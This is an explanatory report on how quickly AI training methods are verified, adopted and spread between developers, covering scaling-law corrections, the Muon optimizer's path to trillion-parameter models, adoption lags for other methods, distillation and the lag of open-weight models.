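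Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, offered a simpler explanation. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to calculate results for models of the sizes Kaplan's team used, leaving out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In their own tiny models, changing only the counting method raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

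Pearce and Song found that optimizer settings mattered little, whereas Porian and colleagues needed to tune them to close the gap. This may be partly because Pearce and Song were explaining Kaplan's published exponent of 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. Both studies agree that Kaplan's team miscounted in a way that mattered most for small models.

The correction also gives some reason for optimism about small tests. The largest budget in Porian and colleagues' experiments was about 2.6×10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/23,000 of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, yet they arrived at almost the same rule. However, they already knew DeepMind's result, and a team in 2020 would have had less reason to suspect its learning-rate warmup.

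Extrapolating a scaling law is risky even when researchers run the tests properly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that a fit needs runs with different ratios of text to parameters. If every run has the same ratio, the fit can't properly separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model. When fitted to such runs, Kaplan's formula explained about 50% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Chinchilla's explained 78%. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were at least three times as large in the farthest extrapolations as within the range of the fitted runs. A newer formula predicted better within that range, but its advantage far outside it varied from slight to large.

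### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, shows how quick verification can be when the models are small. Contestants race to train a GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They all use the same text, and the model may use no more than about 124 million parameters for each token. The starting recipe took 45 minutes. Contestants have since cut that time roughly 30-fold, almost entirely by reducing the amount of calculation rather than by using the chips more efficiently.

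Each record comes with its design, training curve and time, so anyone who can rent eight H100s can check a claim within an hour. The optimizer Muon became known through this competition. The competition also removes some of the problems Narang and colleagues found, since every new method is tested in the same code and has to beat a baseline that many people have already tried hard to improve.

Many of the gains transfer to somewhat larger models. In a second track, for models of about 350 million parameters, most of the progress came from adopting the smaller track's changes, largely in one step. The changes also improved models of 1.5 billion parameters, though by slightly less. But Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to scale. Contestants have a strong incentive to use tricks that work only for their track's model size and target loss,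 such as a finely tuned learning-rate schedule.

A speedrun record is good evidence that a method deserves a larger test, but developers can infer little from it about a run at 10^25 FLOP. The competition would also miss any method that helps only at much larger sizes.

### Do the largest gains need large tests?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the most valuable methods are of just that kind. They distinguish methods that help at every scale from methods with scale-dependent gains. They tested five methods in GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps:

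| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation. Both made the smaller model much less efficient but nearly matched the baseline in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues had classed these two as scale-dependent and the other three as helpful at any scale, and they take the results as support for that division.

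The support is fairly weak. The combined gain of the three methods that should work at any scale fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Neither of the scale-dependent methods beat the baseline. Two model sizes are too few to tell how either trend would continue.

They base their main claim, that the largest advances need large amounts of compute, on published results for other methods. They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, and they class both as scale-dependent. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that such methods may account for about 99% of the total gain so far. He thinks developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

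The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues also found, but it was already obvious in experiments that are very small by today's standards. The figure of 20 to 50 comes from translation models that the Transformer's inventors trained in 2017 with between 3×10^18 and 2×10^19 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP is at least 400,000 times larger.

The question matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without new hardware. Sceptics argue that researchers would run out of compute for experiments, particularly experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Tom Davidson replied to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a month before Josephson's essay.

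Davidson points out that better methods would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller share of a company's compute. He also argues that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and in his view it hadn't.

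Josephson calls this a fair point but thinks it overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's training run, but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier or of what an independent researcher can afford. Such mid-sized tests, guided by theory and researchers' judgement, may be enough to reveal a gain that depends on scale. Companies with a lot of compute would then keep an advantage without constantly running tests near full size.

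The two are closer than they first appear, since both accept that researchers can learn a good deal without near-frontier runs. It remains unclear whether a useful test has to reach a certain absolute size or a certain fraction of the final run. If 10^22 FLOP is enough to reveal a method's trend, the largest test uses 1/1000 of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run and 1/10,000 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so verification takes a smaller share of compute as training runs grow. If the test has to reach a tenth of the final run, the compute it needs grows as fast as the run's.

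Davidson's argument from past progress is hard to check because estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to show whether it has slowed. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla rule from very small runs, which supports his view for smooth trends. HybridNorm is evidence against his view for stability, because it broke down in a model only two and a half times as large as one that had trained normally. Developers can therefore often estimate a method's savings from small, cheap runs, but they may have to pay for a much larger test to find out whether the method will make a full-scale run fail.

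## How long does a new method take to reach large training runs?

The Muon optimizer was used to train a trillion-parameter model about nine months after it set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun. Its history is well documented because early adopters published their methods. They had to fix problems with the optimizer along the way. Nobody has published a measurement of how much compute it saves in the largest runs.

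### What Muon does to an update

Most of a Transformer's parameters are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of signals into another. After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the error. AdamW and Muon both average the gradients from recent batches, and this average is called the momentum. AdamW then rescales each parameter's step separately, based on the size of that parameter's recent gradients, even though the numbers in a matrix work together.

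Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical momentum matrix, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so that the update also moves the weights in directions that would otherwise barely change. If the momentum is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, the update is approximately UVᵀ.

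Finding the exact strengths at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies the same formula five times:

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

This needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do quickly. Each round turns a strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Over five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears.

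Muon updates only the matrices inside the model, while AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output layer and a few smaller sets of parameters. Muon also keeps one running average per parameter, where AdamW keeps two. The PyTorch team, which maintains a widely used library for training models, measured a 9% fall in peak memory use when it fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with Muon.

### From a speed record to a trillion parameters

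Keller Jordan, the founder of the speedrun, first used Muon to set a record in October 2024. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that the method improved the record for matching the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. They also used it to match the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for $175 of compute. A speedrun attempt took less than 10^19 FLOP.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tried Muon on much larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., February 2025) reported that the original version lost its advantage as models grew and trained on more text. Some weights kept growing until the number format could no longer hold them precisely. The researchers solved this by adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already standard in AdamW.

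The other problem was that the size of an update depended on the shape of the matrix. A typical entry in Muon's update to a matrix with A rows and B columns is 1/√max(A, B), or 1/128 for a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384. Large matrices therefore learned too slowly and small ones too fast. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which gives every matrix a typical step of 0.2, about the same as AdamW's. Developers could then reuse the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW, which made Muon much easier to try.

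With both changes in place, the team trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOP. They also trained a matching model with AdamW on the first 1.2 trillion tokens. At the same point in training, the Muon model scored 37 on a coding test, compared with 29 for the AdamW model. The two almost tied on a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW model was slightly ahead on one reasoning test. In May 2025, the American company Essential AI published further tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* and recommended Muon over AdamW.

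Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3×10^24 FLOP. Overly large attention scores, which had not stopped Moonlight, now became a serious problem. A Transformer computes these scores by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and uses them to set how much one token influences another. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest scores climbed past 1,000, which can make training diverge.

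Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head after every update. If the score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the query and key weights enough to bring it back to 100. For a score of 400, for example, it halves both sets of weights. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip" and reported that K2's loss never spiked during pretraining.

Another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, also used Muon to train GLM-4.5, released the same month, and GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model released in February 2026. According to PyTorch, Muon worked poorly with the compressed form of attention in GLM-5 until Zhipu made its own fix, splitting some matrices and processing the part for each attention head separately. PyTorch also lists DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, among the models trained with Muon.

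| Date | Step | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jordan's first NanoGPT record with Muon | 124 million |
| February 2025 | Moonshot publishes Moonlight and its two fixes | 16 billion |
| May 2025 | Essential AI publishes its tests | Up to 4 billion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 billion |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, by PyTorch's account | 1.6 trillion |

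Nine months is the time to K2's release. Moonshot must have committed to Muon earlier, since the run itself took time.

### Does the advantage last as models grow?

Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed about 52% of the compute that carefully tuned AdamW needed to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. Their models had 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, got a much smaller figure. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately for models of 0.1 to 0.5 billion parameters, then used fitted curves to choose the settings for models of 1.2 billion. They found that many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe could double training speed, as large a gain as those claimed for many new optimizers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW,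 the best rivals trained up to 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. From their fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text.

Moonshot's own results also suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to C^−0.052 for Muon and C^−0.054 for AdamW, where C is compute. On this fit, Muon's compute gain at equal loss falls by about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute. Kimi K2 used nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, so a gain of 1.9 would have fallen to about 1.4. Because the published exponents are rounded, the gain could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6. A gain of 1.4 would still save 29% of the compute in a very expensive run.

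In the largest public comparison, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, using about 5×10^22 FLOP. With the same batch size, the smaller model scored higher on average with Muon in mathematics and commonsense reasoning and tied in coding. With Muon, the larger model scored 4.5 points higher in coding but 3 points lower in mathematics. The larger model's Muon run also used batches twice as large and increased the batch size gradually, so the optimizer alone may not explain the difference.

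These results give little sign that Muon falls behind AdamW at that size, although Wen and colleagues' curves might suggest that it does. But the conditions differ. Wen and colleagues found that the gain shrinks with model size but grows with the amount of text, and both NVIDIA models trained on far more text per active parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Khona and colleagues did not calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Moonshot did not publish a matching version of K2 trained with AdamW, so its choice shows only that it expected Muon to improve training.

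Muon can also shorten training time, a benefit that a FLOP count doesn't measure. To use more chips at once, a developer usually has to process more text between updates. Past a certain batch size, the model learns less from each token, so adding chips wastes compute. Essential AI trained 500-million-parameter models with batches of 128,000 to 16 million tokens and found that AdamW lost efficiency faster than Muon as batches grew. Khona and colleagues saw the same pattern with batches of up to 100 million tokens. A developer with many chips may therefore choose Muon even if it saves little compute.

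### Making it run on thousands of chips

AdamW handles each parameter separately, so engineers can cut the optimizer's data into equal slices, one per chip. Muon needs the whole matrix, so in Moonshot's version each chip collected the parts it was missing, ran all five rounds and kept only its own slice of the result. Liu and colleagues estimated that the optimizer typically took only 1% to 3% as long as the rest of a training step.

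The method still made many chips repeat the same work. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, puts Muon's theoretical overhead at 0.5% for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, but notes that existing software could not get the overhead that low because of this repeated work.

NVIDIA later gave each chip whole layers instead of slices, so each chip could calculate its layers' updates without duplicating work. Its engineers also used the symmetry of some of the matrices to skip nearly half the arithmetic in two of the three multiplications in each round. On 256 chips training a model with K2's design, useful calculation per chip was only 2% lower with Muon than with AdamW. For a smaller model on eight chips, it was 4% lower.

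NVIDIA described this work in an April 2026 post. The code is part of Megatron Core, a free library that many developers use for large runs, so they can now turn on Muon with a setting. PyTorch also includes Muon, with Moonshot's scaling rule as an option. Adding Muon to DeepSpeed, another shared library, took more work because DeepSpeed flattened all gradients into one long list before passing them to the optimizer. Its developers had to apply Muon earlier, while the matrices were still intact.

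Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 came out nine months before NVIDIA's post, so the first adopters did not wait for finished support. But Moonshot built its version on an earlier Megatron library, and it published the code. Shared software probably matters most for later adopters that can't spare engineers to rewrite an optimizer.

Such details also affected the timing of SOAP, a close rival of Muon. Vyas and colleagues published it in September 2024, about when Muon appeared, and Wen and colleagues found the two roughly equal in small models. SOAP needs much more memory than Muon, and its standard code saves time by recalculating part of each update only about every ten steps. Khona and colleagues found that this made the loss oscillate in a model of 621 million parameters, though training recovered, and made training diverge at 8 billion parameters. They stabilized SOAP by recalculating at every step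 and including the latest gradient, and an improved version slightly outperformed Muon. These results came in July 2026, a year after Kimi K2.

### Seven other methods

The table below compares Muon's nine months with the times for other methods now in use. Each time runs from the first paper on the method to the first large model whose developer documented using it. A model counts as large if it took at least as much training compute as GPT-3, about 3×10^23 FLOP. The last column is a rough judgement based on published models.

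| Method | First paper | First large documented model | Lag | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | January 2017 | GLaM, December 2021 | 59 months | 2024–2025 |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 months | Mostly as grouped-query |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months | 2023–2024 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 months | 2023 |
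| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 12 months | 2023 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months | Spreading since 2025 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 7 months | A few developers |

FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention in small blocks that fit in a chip's fastest memory. The result is the same apart from rounding, so developers had to check that the code was correct and fast but didn't need to test whether models learned equally well with it. Meta used part of the method in LLaMA nine months after its release, and PyTorch built it into version 2.0 a month later.

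Rotary position embeddings encode word order by rotating each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The change takes a few lines of code, and anyone can test it in a small model. The open research group EleutherAI used it in GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, two months after the first paper. Google used it in a very large model, PaLM, ten months after that.

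With multi-query attention, all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when a model generates text. This mainly makes models cheaper to use, so it was worth little to developers who served few users. It can also slightly reduce quality. Grouped-query attention is a compromise that divides the heads into small groups, each sharing one set. It arrived when chatbots had made it urgent to reduce the cost of serving models. The two-month lag between the grouped-query attention paper and the release of Llama 2 is a little misleading, since Meta trained the Llama 2 models between January and July 2023 and may have started using the method before the paper came out.

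Mixture of experts took the longest to reach large training runs. A small router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. The 2017 paper built this into an LSTM, an architecture the Transformer replaced within months. Engineers also had to move tokens between chips holding different experts, stop the router from overusing a few experts, and keep training stable. Google researchers wrote in 2021 that complexity, communication overhead and instability had held the method back. By September 2026, NVIDIA was describing it on its *Training AI Models* page as one of the defining trends in large-scale training.

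Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one. Developers can add it as a small extra module and remove it after training, so it does little harm if it doesn't help. The larger of NVIDIA's two Muon test models combined multi-token prediction with mixture of experts and grouped-query attention.

DeepSeek's sparse attention learns which earlier tokens matter and skips most of the others, which saves a lot of computation on long text. The first large model to use it came seven months after the first paper. The design changed in that time, so the seven months include further research. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's version in GLM-5 five months later.

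The median lag is nine months when Muon is included. The quick methods either left the model's calculations unchanged, were small additions, or had a developer that urgently needed them. Mixture of experts, by contrast, changed the architecture, the training software and the flow of data between chips all at once.

### Waiting for the next run

A method that changes pretraining usually has to wait for a new model, even after tests have shown that it works. Large pretraining runs take weeks or months:

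| Model | Chips | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 384 A100 | About 117 days |
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100 | About 21 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100 | At least 78 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | About 57 days |

The last two figures are total chip-hours divided by the number of chips. DeepSeek-V3's total of 2.788 million chip-hours includes the later stages of training.

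Suppose a developer starts a large run every six months, each run takes two months, and post-training and safety checks take another two. A method that passes its tests at a random moment waits three months on average for the next run, so it reaches users after about seven months. If it just misses a run, it takes ten. If runs start only once a year, the average rises to ten months and the worst case to sixteen. Faster chips would shorten only the two-month run. Moonshot took five months from publishing its Muon tests to releasing K2, so it probably spent little time waiting for a run to start.

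Muon is hard to adopt after a model has been pretrained with another optimizer. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba, once with Muon and once with AdamW. The Muon version scored lower on all four tests, by 0.3 to 4 points. In another experiment, fine-tuning with Muon worked best when the model had also been pretrained with it. The researchers do not know why changing optimizers hurts results, but it means that developers with good existing models can't get Muon's full benefit without training new ones.

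Developers can make other changes during a run. Moonshot doubled Moonlight's batch size after 200 billion tokens and saved its best mathematics, code and reasoning data for the last 500 billion. Engineers can also pause a run, install faster code that performs the same calculation, such as FlashAttention, and resume from the last saved copy of the model.

Developers can make some architectural changes after pretraining by training the model a little more. In the original experiments on grouped-query attention, converting existing models took 5% of their pretraining compute. DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model by training it on about 950 billion more tokens, around 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Post-training methods don't require waiting for a new pretraining run, because developers can apply them to any model they already have, as many did with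 reasoning.

### Methods that leave no record

The table of lags includes only methods that succeeded and that someone documented, so a method's true first use may be earlier than the first documented one. Since its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI has published little about how it trains its largest models, and its closest competitors are similarly secretive. Any of these companies could have used Muon before Moonshot did, or tested it and decided against it. Even developers who release their models' parameters don't always disclose how they trained them. Liu and colleagues' comparison of Moonlight with other models lists the optimizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as unknown.

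The date of invention can be just as uncertain. Jordan published Muon as a web page and code rather than as a conventional paper, and the blogger varunneal quotes him as saying of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." By late 2025, contestants had cut the NanoGPT record by a further 20% in three months, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements had appeared only in the competition's code. If a large developer adopts one of them years from now, counting from the first paper will make the lag look very short.

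Omitting failed methods distorts the record more. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers whose inventors claimed training speeds 1.4 to 3 times that of AdamW. As of 2025, the only notable adoption was of Muon, in Kimi K2. Muon's lag was nine months, but there was no median lag for all ten yet because fewer than half had reached a large run.

Many of the others may deserve to be ignored. One of them, Sophia, was reported to halve training time, but Wen and colleagues found no significant gain in models of up to 0.5 billion parameters. They traced the original result to code that did not fully shuffle the training text, which had required a low learning rate for AdamW. If an optimizer doesn't work, its disuse doesn't count as adoption lag. But an outside observer can't distinguish it from a good method that nobody has fixed for large runs. Until Khona and colleagues fixed SOAP, a developer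 who saw it diverge at 8 billion parameters could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work either.

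## How quickly do improvements pass from one developer to another?

Well-funded rivals have often matched a new AI capability within a year, and sometimes within a few months. It is harder to tell how quickly they learn the methods behind it, because a rival may know a method long before it releases a model that uses it, or may reach the same result with a different method.

### Papers, code and trained models

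A paper gives rivals the idea behind a method and some evidence that it works, but it usually leaves out the training data, many of the settings and the failed experiments. Open code supplies the exact implementation, which saves other developers a lot of engineering. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, other developers can see the architecture and build on the trained model, but they can't tell from the parameters how it was trained.

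Early imitations of GPT-3 show that developers need much more than a published paper to match a model. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the model's parameters. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, written by Ben Cottier in 2022, examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out. The first successful attempt to reproduce GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

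Cottier counted a model as a replication only if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original. Most developers who could afford to copy GPT-3 preferred to build something larger or better, so the seven months between GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher is closer to the time a leading rival needed. The gap would have looked like 19 months to an outside observer, because DeepMind published its paper on Gopher a year after training it.

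Cottier concluded that compute held followers back the most, with engineering expertise second. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and that experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. Meta's figures two years later were $1.7 million and $6 million, and its core team had 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3. Newer chips explain part of the fall in cost, and published insights and free software had made the work easier. Even so, Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built such a model alone in those two years.

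DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but in Cottier's view they did not know that a very large language model would be so useful. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, anyone else would have taken another six months to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. His 90% range was 1 to 18 months.

### Staff who change employer

Developers can learn less from papers now that OpenAI and its closest rivals no longer describe their methods in detail. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

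A researcher who changes employers can bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising methods failed and how to rescue an unstable training run. The researcher can't bring the old employer's code, data or chips, so the new employer still has to rebuild the method and test it. Nobody has measured how long this usually takes.

Hiring also moves knowledge towards the richest companies. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, but the large companies also recruit from rivals and universities. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

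### Knowing that something is possible

Rivals can start imitating a result even if its developer explains little, because knowing that a problem can be solved justifies spending heavily on it.

In one well-documented case, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. The team published its own system, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the full details of AlphaFold 2. Until then, the team had known the general design but not the exact architecture or training method. By Ho's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold also used roughly half as much training compute, so the missing details may not explain the whole difference.

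Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its parameters and a description of its training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. The new method was part of post-training, so rivals didn't have to wait for another pretraining run to use it.

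Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after OpenAI announced o1. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks. If that is true, the time between the two releases greatly overstates how long Anthropic took to learn the method. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement understates the lag by leaving out the period when nobody else knew.

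### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer reproduce the results of a method without learning the method. For example, if the stronger model works through problems step by step, the new model can learn to do the same, even if its developer doesn't know how the original developer achieved it.

It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text it had used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table compares their scores with R1's on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

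| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but only about two-thirds of it on GPQA. Ho estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

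He thinks the saving is probably several-fold for a broad range of skills, though he calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it may explain only some of that result. Another example is GPT-5 mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5. People comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

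Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Such data can improve a model's post-training, but a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably still has to build its own reinforcement learning system.

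### How much do developers still differ?

If good methods reached everyone quickly, developers would get similar results from the same compute. Mertens and colleagues tested the extent to which this holds for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression to relate each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. They treated the remaining variation as specific to each model. Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69% if the developer and release period stayed the same.

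The 7.5-fold gain common to all developers comes from the effect of the release period, and it may include independent discoveries as well as copying. The developer effect measures how efficient a company was on average compared with small developers. Microsoft's advantage was 61-fold and DeepSeek's was 2.3-fold, a 26-fold difference between two large companies. The developer effect can include access to a stronger teacher model as well as a company's data and algorithms.

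The estimates are least certain for the companies that outsiders most suspect of having secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all appear more efficient than small developers, but the regression can't rule out that they had no advantage. The 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from the same company is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the inclusion of experimental and specialised models as well as any delay in sharing improvements between teams. On a mathematics test, where specialisation probably matters more, the difference was 186-fold.

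These differences had little effect on which models scored highest. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the sample, to GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on an outside estimate of about 4×10^27 FLOP, which may well be too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later and unusually large model. GPT-4.5 also appeared surprisingly inefficient for an OpenAI model, as one would expect if the estimate overstated its compute. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any of the models from that source, compute remained the most important factor at the frontier.

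Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15%, after adjusting for lucky guesses, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally.

Mertens and colleagues infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Their developer effects can't establish this, because each is a single average over two and a half years. A company that is always three times as efficient as its rivals may have one secret that nobody ever copies, or it may find a new threefold improvement every six months, just as its rivals finish copying the last one. The regression would give it the same developer effect in both cases, because its average advantage is the same. The sample had too few models per company to test whether the effects changed over time. It also excluded reasoning models, and so missed the fastest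 known case of imitation.

### What happens when everyone has the same methods

A numerical example illustrates the access effect and the performance effect described by Pilz and colleagues. Suppose three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million per training run. Each year, better chips and methods triple the effective compute that a dollar buys, and all three developers get these improvements at the same time. A new capability requires the amount of effective compute that $3 billion would buy today.

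The largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the second after about three and the smallest after about seven. This spread to smaller developers is the access effect. But by the time the second developer reaches it, the largest is training models with ten times the effective compute the capability requires. This performance effect keeps the largest developer ahead for as long as extra performance is useful.

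A lead in performance sometimes stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has little left to gain and followers catch up. In other markets, such as automated trading, even a slight advantage can be worth a great deal. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

### The lag of open-weight models

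The most regular measurements of the lag between developers compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, they took the best open model on each day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months.

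The four-month estimate favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more to public ones. In addition, closed developers don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

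The lag also doesn't measure how far an open model is from the current frontier. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Models with the same score aren't necessarily equally useful either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as closed models.

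None of these figures measures how long a developer takes to adopt a method. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, both increase their compute fourfold a year, and methods improve threefold a year. If the follower adopts every method as soon as the leader does, its models will still be 11 months behind, because effective compute takes that long to grow tenfold. If it adopts every method six months late, its models will be 14 months behind. A capability lag can therefore be long even when methods spread immediately, and in this example a six-month delay in adoption adds less than three months to it.

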